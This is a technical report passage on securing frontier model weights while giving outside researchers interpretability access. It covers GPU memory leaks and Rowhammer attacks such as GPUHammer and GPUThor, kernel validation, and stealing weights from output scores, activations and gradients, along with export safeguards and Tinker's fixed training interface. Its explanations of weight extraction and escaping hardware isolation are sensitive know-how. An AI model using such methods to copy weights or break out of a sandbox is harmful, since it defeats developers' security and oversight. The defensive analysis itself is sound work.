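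This arrangement protects the weights only from kernels in other processes. A custom attention kernel inside the model's process can read them, as can any other code in that process.

Hosts can share GPUs between processes in several ways. In time-sharing, the processes take turns on the chip. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs kernels from several processes at once. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one chip into as many as seven hardware partitions. According to *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), a paper on leaks between linked GPUs, each partition has its own cache banks, memory controllers and paths to memory.

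| Arrangement | What it separates | What users still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | Address spaces | Caches, memory chips and the driver |
| MPS | Address spaces | The same, and a serious error in one process can stop the others |
| MIG | Address spaces, cache banks, memory controllers and memory chips | Some hardware that translates addresses or moves data; the driver, if users are in containers |
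| A whole GPU per user | The entire chip and its memory | Links between GPUs; the driver, if users are in containers |

Cloud companies share GPUs because many customers need only a fraction of one. A host of a very large model has less reason to share them. The hypothetical one-terabyte model requires at least thirteen GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, so adding one for a visitor costs little by comparison. A visitor's kernel has to share a GPU with the model only if it replaces part of the model.

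### LeftoverLocals: data left in fast memory

Page tables control access to a GPU's main memory. Each compute unit (a group of cores) also has a small scratch area called local memory, which some GPUs did not clear between users. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) tested 11 devices from seven vendors with two programs. One filled local memory with a known value, and the other, running as a different user or in a different container, checked whether it could read that value.

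On devices from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, a GPU kernel could read data that another program's kernel had left in local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf did not find the leak on the Imagination device they tested, but Google found it on other Imagination devices. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their devices were unaffected, and two tests on an Intel machine did not find the leak. Earlier academic work had found memory leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, which may be why NVIDIA had already dealt with the problem.

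Sorensen and Khlaaf then spied on a chatbot running on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer card. Its 84 compute units have 64 KB of local memory each, so one kernel run could leak about 5.5 MB. Over the roughly 33 layers of the seven-billion-parameter model, this added up to 181 MB per query. The attacking program reconstructed the chatbot's answers with only small mistakes. However, it relied on a published copy of the same model, and the team had replaced one of the chatbot's routines with a better-optimised version of their own.

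An attacker has no such copy of a closed model, but the leaked data also included about 80 MB of weights per query. At that rate, 12,500 queries would leak a terabyte. Many of the fragments would probably be repeats, because they are whatever remains when a kernel finishes. Sorensen and Khlaaf also note that the fragments were too small to reconstruct the whole computation.

By February 2024, Apple had fixed its newest chips, Qualcomm had issued a patch for some devices and Imagination had released a fix, while AMD was still working on one. The remedy is to clear local memory after each kernel, before another program's kernel can run. One driver for AMD cards already cleared memory with a separate kernel, but an attacker's kernel could run first. A host with AMD hardware can repeat the two-program test on its own machines, which is worthwhile because the published tests covered phones, laptops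 and consumer cards but no data-centre accelerators.

### GPUHammer and its successors

A memory chip stores bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. If a program accesses some rows very rapidly, a nearby row can lose charge and some of its bits can flip, even if the program has no permission to access that row. This effect is called Rowhammer. Researchers had studied it in ordinary computer memory for a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced it on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a discrete workstation graphics card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory.

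The team attacked four of the card's memory banks and found eight bits that flipped. They ran an image classifier as the victim, time-sharing the GPU with the attacking program, and arranged for the victim's weights to land on a vulnerable bit. They tried four of the flips against five well-known classifiers. Two flips reduced every model's accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The other two had almost no effect.

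The difference comes from how a computer stores a 16-bit number. Five of the bits form an exponent, and changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the layer's output. The two harmless flips changed bits that have only a small effect on the value.

GPUHammer damaged weights but could not read them. On the same type of card, Lin and colleagues' GPUBreach attack flipped a bit in a page table, which let an ordinary kernel rewrite its own page table and reach all of the GPU's memory. Finding a usable bit took about three hours, and the attack itself took less than 20 seconds. The attacker then copied all the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model, about 16 GB, in about a minute and a half while another process was using the model. In a separate test, changing one instruction in NVIDIA's standard mathematics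 library reduced the accuracy of five classifiers to about 0.1%. Checking the weights for tampering would not reveal this change because it leaves the weights intact.

The attack also spread from the GPU to the rest of the machine. NVIDIA's driver accepted messages from the GPU without checking them, so a program that controlled the GPU's memory could forge a message and take over the operating system. This worked even when the attacker was the GPU's only user. Giving each visitor a whole GPU is therefore not enough if the visitor's container shares a driver with the model. The visitor also needs a virtual machine with its own driver.

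Both attacks assumed that the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the memory controller can repair any single flipped bit and detect two. On the A6000, it uses about 6% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3% to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left it off by default. NVIDIA recommended turning it on.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) bypassed this defence with a more intense access pattern. It produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, up to 23,500 times as many as GPUHammer. Flips were so common that two or three sometimes fell within one protected block, which ECC cannot repair. On the A6000 with ECC on, the team gained full control of the host machine after four days of preparation. Even a failed attempt does damage, because a double flip stops everything running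 on the card, and the team could cause about one an hour.

NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a federation of research computing centres, passed the advice on to its members. NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the machine's main memory a device can reach. It also recommends monitoring for memory errors and using data-centre GPUs where security matters most. A driver update alone does not solve the problem. NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or greatly limit the takeover of the host. Lin and colleagues report a takeover with the IOMMU on, but it needed a triple flip, and they found only one. Their more common double flips gave control of the host only with the IOMMU off.

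The most reassuring result for a frontier model's host is that none of these experiments flipped a bit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind used in the data-centre GPUs that usually run large models. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, which has HBM, and GPUThor found none on the HBM cards it tested. Neither paper concludes that HBM is immune. Its built-in error correction can hide single flips, and GPUThor multiplied the known flip rate on GDDR6 cards within about a year. The clearest practical lesson is to keep visitors' kernels off workstation cards that also hold anything secret.

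### Leaks between hardware partitions

MIG should stop Rowhammer attacks between users because it gives them separate memory chips, but it does not separate everything. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, a 2024 survey, cites earlier work in which two partitions shared a cache of address translations and could use it to pass messages.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports a newer security gap in NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU. The chip counts how often the GPU uses each block of the CPU's memory and moves busy blocks closer to the GPU. All MIG partitions share these counters, and containers also share the driver that moves the blocks. Two cooperating programs in different partitions used the counters to send about 8,500 bits per second, with a 1.5% error rate. A single program could usually tell which language model a neighbouring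 program was running, and could estimate the length of a prompt to within about five tokens on average.

At 8,500 bits per second, sending the trillion-weight model at four bits per weight would take about 15 years, and the attacker would need an accomplice that could already read the weights. The channel is of little use for stealing a large model, but it could send a 256-bit encryption key in a fraction of a second, and other visitors may want to keep their prompts private. NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not regard the finding as a security issue because the leak was coarse and untrusted users do not share the link between the chips. The researchers replied that the attack doesn't require users to share it.

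### Honeycomb: checking a kernel before it runs

Separate GPUs don't protect against a kernel that has to run inside the model, so the host has to examine the kernel itself. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes one option, which is to monitor the kernel as it runs and compare its behaviour with records of trusted runs. This suits a standard kernel that runs every day, but a researcher's new kernel has no trusted runs to compare with.

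*Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead proves in advance that a kernel will stay within its permitted memory. It divides a program's GPU memory into four regions with different rules, and a kernel may write only to the one called private. The check works on the compiled kernel, so no one has to trust the compiler.

The validator first works out every path the kernel can take through its instructions. It rejects a kernel that jumps to an address computed at run time, changes its own code, or reads a register before it is set.

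Next it finds a formula for the address that each memory instruction uses. One of the paper's examples is a kernel that fills an array with a single value. It runs as 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one four-byte number. Thread t of block b writes to the address

base + 4 × (256b + t),

where base is the start of the array. The largest possible values are b = 127 and t = 255, so the last write begins 131,068 bytes after the start. The validator then checks whether that address lies inside the private region. It can do so before knowing the exact value of base because the developer supplies preconditions, which are limits on the kernel's inputs. A monitor checks the real inputs against these limits each time the program launches the kernel.

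A proof covers every possible run of the kernel, but the validator can't always find a proof. The usual obstacle is an indirect access, where the kernel reads a number from memory and uses it as a position in an array. The developer then has to add a check that runs with the kernel, or rewrite the code. The compiler can also cause problems. In one test program, it compressed a simple subtraction into a single instruction that the validator couldn't interpret, so the team had to rewrite the line.

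Mai and colleagues tested 23 applications on an AMD gaming card. Running times ranged from 11% shorter to 27% longer than on the normal system. One small language model ran 2% slower, and another ran at about the same speed. Validation happened only once per kernel and took at most about 30 milliseconds. Developers had to do most of the work. The program for training a small GPT model needed 44 added checks and 1,529 preconditions, though a script could generate the preconditions.

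These results are encouraging for interpretability. The core of the attention step uses only activations, not weights, so a host could keep the weights in memory that visitors' kernels can't read and still accept a custom attention kernel. No one has tested Honeycomb for this purpose. The sparse autoencoder kernel is harder to prove safe and would need extra checks, because it looks up matrix rows by the index of each active feature, which is an indirect memory access.

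Honeycomb doesn't protect against side channels, and Mai and colleagues leave Rowhammer to other defences. A GPUThor-style kernel could pass validation, since it accesses only memory it is allowed to use. Adapting the system to NVIDIA's chips would also be difficult, because a validator has to know exactly what each instruction does. Sorensen and Khlaaf note that NVIDIA documents its instruction set in only a few short tables.

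### What AI-written proofs could change

Honeycomb's validator is deliberately simple because everyone has to trust it. A host could accept more complicated GPU kernels if each came with a proof that a small program could check, but such proofs have been very laborious to write. The best-known example, the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

Such proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, in a project with a company called Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found. A visiting researcher might soon be able to ask a model for a proof to go with a new kernel. The host would then have to trust only the checker and the statement being proved, not the researcher or the model.

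The project's results do not yet extend that far. One of its proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. But a GPU kernel runs thousands of threads at once, and a host would want a guarantee for inputs of every size it allows. Freedom from memory errors also does not guarantee secrecy, because a kernel with permission to read the weights can copy them into its output without causing a memory error.

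### Composition attacks

Kernels that the host has approved individually can still leak weights when run in sequence. Suppose one approved kernel multiplies any array by a number and puts the result in working memory, and another exports an array from working memory. Both are useful, but a visitor could use them to take a matrix of weights off the host by multiplying it by one and exporting the result. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls this a composition attack and says that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

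Testing every combination of approved operations is infeasible. With 50 operations, there are about 10^17 sequences of ten steps, even before counting different inputs. The draft standard mentions two approaches that look promising.

The first is to attest the sequence of tasks. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's firmware attests to the order in which tasks run, so the machine's main processor need not be trusted. This would suit a large patching study, where the host could approve one sequence and the researcher could run it 10,000 times on different data. It would suit exploratory work much less, since each new idea needs a new sequence and a new approval.

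The second approach is to allow only fused kernels that someone has verified to be safe both alone and in combination. One such kernel might read the weights, compute an entire layer and output only the resulting activations. Visitors could then arrange these kernels freely, because none of them leaves weights where another could export them. Thiergart and colleagues note that this requires no help from the chip's manufacturer but may be more complicated for the host to build. It also brings back the problem that led researchers to write their own attention kernels, because they can't see the intermediate values inside a fused kernel. The host would have to decide in advance which of these values each kernel can output.

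### Which reference experiments need custom kernels

None of the five experiments strictly requires a custom kernel, though two of them can benefit from one.

| Experiment | Use for a custom kernel | Where it would run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train a linear probe | None | – |
| 2. Patch or steer activations | Only to change attention patterns inside a fused step | In the model's process |
| 3. Train a sparse autoencoder | Skips inactive features, saving almost half the multiplications needed to process a vector | On a separate GPU |
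| 4. Search for inputs using gradients | None | – |
| 5. Inspect weight matrices | None; standard libraries compute singular values | – |

A host could therefore refuse custom kernels at first and still support most of this work. It would have to define "custom" carefully, because PyTorch can generate new kernels automatically to make a program faster. If the host allowed only approved kernels, some researchers who had never knowingly written a kernel would have to turn that feature off.

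The host could also write an autoencoder kernel and an attention kernel that keeps totals, have both reviewed once, and offer them to every visitor. Refusing custom kernels would then mainly affect researchers who want to measure something inside a fused step that the host's kernels don't record. For them, the host could run the slower, unfused version of the model on short texts, since an attention table for 1,000 tokens takes up only 2 MB.

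## What exported activations and outputs reveal about the weights

Even if the sandbox is secure and every kernel is harmless, the host sends out results computed from the weights. Someone who collects enough of these results can sometimes reconstruct part of the model without reaching the machine that stores it. The risk differs considerably between output scores, activations and gradients.

### Output scores and the final layer

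To choose its next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, known as a logit. The scores come from one last matrix multiplication,

z = Wh,

where h is the final activation vector, W is the model's last matrix and z is the list of scores. Vocabularies are much larger than widths. If the hypothetical one-terabyte model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, z has 100,000 entries, but the 10,000 numbers in h determine all of them.

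Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same 10,000 columns of W. After someone has collected 10,000 independent lists, each new list is a combination of the earlier ones. The maximum number of independent lists is the model's width. Rounding errors make these combinations inexact, so an attacker finds the width by looking for a sharp drop in the singular values of the collected lists.

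Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this into an attack on commercial models. They first tested it on six open models, and for five of them the estimated width was within one of the true value. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 because the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

The attacker can also use the same lists to recover WG, where W is the last matrix and G is an unknown square matrix that mixes W's columns. The attacker can't determine G from the scores alone, because a model with a different last matrix and matching changes in its earlier layers would produce identical scores.

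Commercial services typically returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but they let customers add a bias to any token's score. The team added a large bias to four unlikely tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was normally most likely, and then subtracted the bias from the result. By repeating this across the vocabulary, they could rebuild the full list of scores.

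OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the team not to publish the last two. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and spent less than $1,000 to estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. They thought the leak could also help customers check whether a provider had quietly changed a model.

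The last matrix is a small part of a large model. In the hypothetical model, it has a billion weights, or 0.1% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning this matrix and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

### What providers changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response. OpenAI stopped customers' biases from affecting the log-probabilities it returned. The attack then took more queries but remained possible, because an attacker can measure a token's score without seeing any probabilities by raising the token's bias until the model outputs it. The best version of this method needed about 3.7 queries per score.

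*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers had gone further by July 2026. They no longer let users bias the scores, and they returned a log-probability only for the token the model had chosen. The 2024 attack doesn't work on such a service.

Ellis and colleagues showed that attackers can still estimate the width, but at a much higher cost. They used strange sequences of characters as prompts to make the model's next token close to random, and sampled each prompt up to a million times. Eventually the same large set of tokens had appeared after many different prompts, which gave them a table of scores to analyse as before. On 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, their estimates of the width were off by 23% on average, and four were exact. Response times also gave rough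 estimates of the number of layers. The attack typically needed about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens. It cost 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 method.

Visiting researchers, however, need the outputs that commercial services have withdrawn. Bucknall and Trager included output probabilities among the core features they recommended for a research interface. A host that exports raw activations cannot hide the model's width, because a recipient can count the entries in a vector.

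There has been little progress in recovering weights beyond the last layer. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that better techniques alone would not solve the problem. In a toy model of width 64, the outputs left 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one inner matrix undetermined, because the inputs never used most of the directions on which that matrix could act. However, a thief would not need those parameters, since they don't affect the model's behavior. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) offers theory on recovering the weights of attention layers from queries, but in a simplified setting with no immediate implications for real models.

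### Activations on both sides of a matrix

Exported activations make the weights easier to recover because the recipient no longer has to infer the model's internal vectors. The following argument applies ordinary linear algebra to the hypothetical model and does not describe a published attack.

A matrix W inside the model turns an activation vector x into y = Wx. If the host exports both x and y, and W has two rows and two columns, two pairs can be enough to recover W. For example, x = (1, 1) might give y = (5, 7), and x = (1, 2) might give y = (7, 8). Subtracting the first pair from the second shows that x = (0, 1) would give y = (2, 1), which is W's second column. Subtracting that column from (5, 7) leaves the first column, (3, 6).

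A matrix with n inputs takes n independent pairs. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the x vectors, and Y the matrix whose columns are the matching y vectors. Then Y = WX, and

W = YX⁻¹.

At a width of 10,000, a recipient needs 10,000 pairs, which take up 400 MB at two bytes per number. These pairs determine a square matrix of 100 million weights, which takes up 200 MB at the same precision, or 100 MB at the hypothetical model's one byte per weight. Each token produces a pair, so about 20 pages of varied text would be enough.

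The calculation works only if the activations and outputs are precise enough. A two-byte number has only about three significant digits, and computing X⁻¹ can magnify the rounding errors. Using more pairs helps because the errors partly cancel. If the activations varied equally in all directions, 20,000 pairs would leave an error of well under 1% of a typical weight. That would usually be enough to recover a one-byte weight exactly, since it can have only 256 possible values. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so an attacker would need more pairs and might still recover part of the matrix only approximately.

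Applying a simple function to the matrix's output does little to protect the weights. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Every positive output is therefore still an entry of Wx, so the recipient only needs enough text for each entry to be positive 10,000 times.

Researchers usually export activations from between whole blocks, and this is what protects the weights. A block, often called a layer, is the repeating unit of a language model. It contains an attention step and several matrices with non-linear functions between them, and it adds its result to the vector it received. A recipient who sees only a block's inputs and outputs therefore can't isolate a single matrix to solve for. They would have to train a replacement block on the recorded pairs, which would produce an imitation of the original.

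*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) combines recovering some of a network's weights with further training to produce a complete working network. Several stages required gradients, activations from inside the network or the true weights of earlier layers, so the paper describes the result as assisted extraction. An ordinary customer has none of these, but a visiting researcher may well have the gradients and activations. However, the experiments copied classifiers, which are much easier to copy than large language models.

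Weights at the two ends of a language model are easier to recover from exported data than weights inside its blocks. Before the first block, a token's activation vector is usually that token's row in a table of weights, so exporting the vector exports those weights. The model's last matrix turns the final activation vector into the list of scores. A researcher who exports both the vector and the scores for 10,000 tokens, about 2.2 GB of data, can solve for that matrix without the unknown G that limited the 2024 attack. The table and the matrix together hold about 0.2% of the hypothetical model's weights. The host could withhold the vectors at these two points, with little inconvenience to most researchers, or decide that it can tolerate losing these weights.

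Activations also carry information about the text that produced them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a method that searches, token by token, for the text whose activations match a leaked set. The method requires the model's weights, so it can't be used to steal them, and a researcher who supplied the text learns nothing new from it. But if visitors are allowed to study other people's conversations, the host should guard the exported activations as carefully as the conversations.

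### Gradients

A gradient can reveal weights even more directly. For a model that computes a single weighted sum, f(x) = w · x, the gradient with respect to the input is w itself, so one query gives away the whole model. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to networks with two layers of weights and ReLU between them. Such a network computes

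f(x) = w₁ max(A₁ · x, 0) + … + wₕ max(Aₕ · x, 0),

where each of the h terms is a unit that is either on or off. The gradient stays constant as long as the same units are on. When the input crosses the boundary at which unit i switches on or off, the gradient jumps by wᵢAᵢ, which is that unit's weights up to a sign. The attacker moves along a straight line through the space of inputs, repeatedly halves the interval until two nearby points have different gradients, and subtracts one gradient from the other. A separate step finds the signs.

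This takes on the order of h log h queries. Without gradients, the number of queries also grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. But each gradient contains d numbers, so the attacker still has to receive about as many numbers as the network has weights.

An approximate copy can take much less. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions. It reports that Milli and colleagues copied a network that reads handwritten digits to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries using labels alone. In a later study it reviews, an imitation of an image classifier reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries with gradients, while an earlier method without gradients used 20 million.

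Language models are much harder targets than small networks. Carlini and colleagues explain that exact attacks on small networks do not carry over to language models because language models accept tokens instead of continuous inputs, return scores with limited precision, contain attention and other complications, and are vastly bigger. A research interface could remove the first two obstacles. For example, RAND's suggested calls for trusted researchers accept any input vector and return a gradient at the input. The remaining obstacles are serious, and none of these studies shows anyone overcoming them on a large language model.

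The last layer is again the exception, because the gradient of a single token's score with respect to the final activation vector is exactly that token's row of the last matrix, just as the gradient of w · x with respect to x is w. A host that offers these gradients would release the matrix row by row. The gradient search in the fourth reference experiment doesn't need these gradients, because it uses gradients at the input, which depend on every layer at once.

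### Exact copies, imitations and limits on bytes

Limiting outgoing data also limits how much of the weights a thief can learn, because a file of N bits can distinguish at most 2^N possibilities. If a usable copy of the weights takes at least 500 GB, as RAND's four-bit figure implies, then 10 GB of exports can determine at most 2% of it. This bound applies to activations, scores, gradients and any extraction method, including those not yet invented. It fails only if the thief already knows much about the weights, for instance from a leaked earlier version of the model.

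Solving for matrices falls well short of the bound. Each matrix requires exporting 400 MB, so 10 GB is enough for 25 matrices, or 0.25% of the model. A thief could improve on that by working through the model in order, because someone who already had the earlier layers could compute x on their own computer and export only y.

The counting argument doesn't apply to distillation, which means training a new model, the student, to give the same answers as an existing one. The student can be useful without sharing any weights with the original, and it can start from an open model that already handles language well. A limit on bytes that rules out an exact copy can therefore still let out enough answers to train an imitation. For example, a million answers of 4 KB each come to 4 GB, while a yearly limit of 1% of the model's size would allow 10 GB.

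It is harder to say how good such an imitation would be. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used large-scale automated querying to distil its models. The allegation concerned misuse of OpenAI's ordinary customer service, not theft through privileged access. If it was right, any company that sells access to its models already risks distillation, and a few dozen researchers reading text answers add little to that risk.

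Deeper access could make distillation more efficient because the student could learn from more than the output text. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment with image classifiers in which each prediction came with a map of which parts of the image had mattered. The maps improved the attacker's copy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and up to 9.25 points on a harder set of photographs. An activation vector from the hypothetical model contains 10,000 numbers per token, so it might also help a student, but this extrapolates from much smaller systems.

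The risk to a host depends partly on whether an experiment makes the model generate text or only read it. Training a sparse autoencoder can involve running the model on 500 million tokens of published text without generating any. A visitor who requests a million new answers to programming questions is collecting data useful for distillation, even if the files are small. The host therefore has to monitor the number and kind of texts the model generates as well as the volume of data exported. Hurel and colleagues recommend reviewing query patterns and using contracts that forbid evaluators from logging data in ways that resemble distillation.

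### Ways to make exports safer

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably control such risks, and that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability. They group log-probabilities, activations and input embeddings in one middle level of access. This level is too broad for a host that plans to export data, because an input embedding is a row of weights, while an activation vector from the middle of the model reveals no weight directly.

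A host can withhold some activations or alter them before export. The effects on research in the table below are inferred from how each experiment works, since none of these studies measured them.

| Measure | Linear probe | Patching and steering | Sparse autoencoder | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export only one side of each matrix | Works at the permitted points | Works if the host applies the changes | Works at the permitted points | Unaffected |
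| Round each number to one byte | Little loss | Little loss | May lose faint features | Little loss |
| Rotate vectors secretly | No loss | Host must rotate vectors back | Little loss | Host must choose the tokens |
| Project vectors to 1,000 numbers | Some loss | Cannot rebuild a vector to insert | Poor | Poor |
| Add noise | Needs more examples | Hides small effects in saved vectors | Loses faint features | Needs more steps |
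| Export only finished results | Works | Works | Works if trained at the host | Works |

The host could let visitors export activations from only one side of a weight matrix. This withholds the input-output pairs needed to calculate W, and it would restrict researchers little, because most of them already work with activations from between blocks. However, two visitors could export different sides for the same text and combine them, so the host would have to set the same permitted export points for everyone.

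**Rounding.** Halving the precision halves the size of every export, but an attacker can make up for some of the lost precision by using more pairs, because rounding errors differ from one text to the next and partly cancel. Carlini and colleagues tested a related case by storing the weights of an open model, LLaMA-7B, in eight and then four bits. They recovered the same width with the same number of queries.

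In **random projection**, the host multiplies every vector by a secret random matrix before export. If that matrix is a rotation, it preserves lengths and angles, so a probe trained on the rotated vectors is as accurate as before. But Carlini and colleagues proved that rotating all of a model's internal vectors and adjusting the weights to match leaves its outputs unchanged, so a thief who recovered the rotated weights would have a working model. Projecting each vector from 10,000 numbers down to 1,000 makes the export ten times smaller, but it discards information only if the host always uses the same projection. If the projection changed each time, a visitor could export the same vector ten times and reassemble it.

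**Noise.** In Khilar's toy model, random noise in the scores never hid the width, even when it was as large as the scores. The error in the recovered last matrix grew in proportion to the noise. Noise therefore protects the weights better than the architecture. The noise should be the same each time a visitor submits the same text, since otherwise they could average it away. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes disturbing the scores more selectively, with a method adapted from text watermarking, to hide the width while keeping the model useful. Noise may do little against distillation. Oksuz and colleagues report a test in which simple disturbances to the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

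**Exporting only finished results** reduces exports the most of these measures, by a factor of a million for the linear probe. It makes exploratory work harder, because a researcher who wants to browse raw activations without yet knowing what to look for would have to do so on the host's machines.

Even a finished probe can carry raw data if the visitor chooses the labels. Suppose a visitor trains 10,000 probes by least squares on the same 10,000 independent vectors, each time labelling a different vector 1 and all the others 0. The visitor can then calculate all the original vectors from the probes, which take up 200 MB. The host can block this by testing each probe on texts it was not trained on and releasing only those that still work. The test should reject probes that have only memorised a single vector, without blocking real ones, such as a probe for flattery.

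## Tinker: training a hosted model through a few fixed calls

A host that computes results on its own machines still needs a way for researchers to specify what to compute. RAND's first alternative was a fixed query interface, which accepts no code from users. Tinker, a service from the American company Thinking Machines, applies this idea to fine-tuning. It launched in October 2025 and now offers models with up to a trillion parameters, according to Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026). Anyone can download these models, so the company doesn't have to keep their weights secret, but a host with closed weights could use the same design.

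### How adapters separate users

Tinker leaves the model's own weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Where the original model multiplies an activation vector x by a weight matrix W, the adapted model computes

y = (W + BA)x,

and training changes only A and B. If W is 10,000 by 10,000 and the adapter has rank 32, then A has 32 rows of 10,000 numbers and B has 10,000 rows of 32. Together they contain 640,000 numbers, compared with 100 million in W. The default rank is 32, according to Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient*, and users can choose which kinds of matrix receive an adapter.

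All users share W, and each has a separate adapter made up of A and B. A visitor who trains the model to misbehave therefore changes only their own adapter, and the next visitor gets the original model. This deals with a form of tampering that RAND's security levels do not cover.

Sharing W also saves hardware. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* explains that a pool of machines trains adapters for several users at once, in repeated rounds called clock cycles. If visitors trained all the weights instead, each would need a separate one-terabyte copy of the hypothetical model. But only Tinker's software separates users whose adapters train in the same pool, so a bookkeeping mistake could mix up their data.

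Tinker also restricts access through permissions. According to Thinking Machines' *Data Model & Permissions*, organisations are isolated from one another, and each project within an organisation has its own members. Only the person who started a session can run training steps in it. A user with the narrowest role can query a finished model but can't see how it was trained. A research host could give each visiting team its own organisation.

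### One training step

The researcher's program runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU. It prepares the training texts, decides what to do next and sends requests to the server. The table shows a typical step, using the call names in Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*.

| Call | What the user sends | What happens beside the weights | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward_backward | Texts as token numbers, target tokens and the name of a loss function | The server runs the model and computes the adapter's gradient | The loss and the target tokens' log-probabilities |
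| optim_step | Settings such as the learning rate | The server updates A and B | A confirmation |
| sample | A prompt and settings | The adapted model generates text | The generated tokens |
| save_state | A name | The server stores the adapter and the optimizer's state | The location of the saved files |

The optimizer turns gradients into updates. The reference for forward_backward also lists gradients among its results. A training loop doesn't need to receive them, and a host with secret weights should keep them on the server.

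Researchers often want to invent their own loss function, which would normally mean sending code. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes a way around this. The server first returns the log-probability ℓ of each target token. The researcher's computer calculates the loss L and how much it would change with each ℓ:

gᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ.

The researcher's computer sends back only g₁, g₂, …, the derivatives of the loss L with respect to the tokens' log-probabilities ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …. The server treats these numbers as constants and computes the gradient of g₁ℓ₁ + g₂ℓ₂ + …, which by the chain rule equals the gradient of L. For example, if the loss is the sum of the squared log-probabilities, and two tokens have log-probabilities of −0.5 and −2, the researcher's computer sends −1 and −4 but not the formula for the loss. The extra pass through the model raises the amount of computation by half, and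 a step can take up to three times as long.

Tinker now also has a faster option. Version 0.38.0 of its software, which Thinking Machines' *The official Python SDK for the tinker API* dates to 5 November 2026, lets users register a custom loss that runs on the server. The reference for the call doesn't specify what form users submit the function in or how the server isolates it. If users submit Python code, the server is running visitors' programs. But the function works only on log-probabilities and the user's own data, so a host could run it in a virtual machine with no weights or network connection and still avoid most of the delay.

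Other companies offer similar calls. According to Baseten's *Migrate from Tinker*, most Tinker scripts run on Baseten's service after one change to the installation. Together AI's *API Reference* lists calls with the same names for training adapters or full weights. A visiting researcher could therefore debug a script on an open model elsewhere and bring it to the host only when it works. Casper and colleagues proposed a similar approach using a mock model.

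### What the design protects

Because losses are computed on the user's side, researchers can run very different training experiments without putting a program on the machines that hold the weights. Running researchers' code on machines with access to the weights is common even inside AI companies, according to *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a post that the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research published shortly after Tinker's launch. Its author guesses that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier companies work this way. Thinking Machines, however, describes Tinker as the same interface that frontier laboratories use internally. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and neither comes with data.

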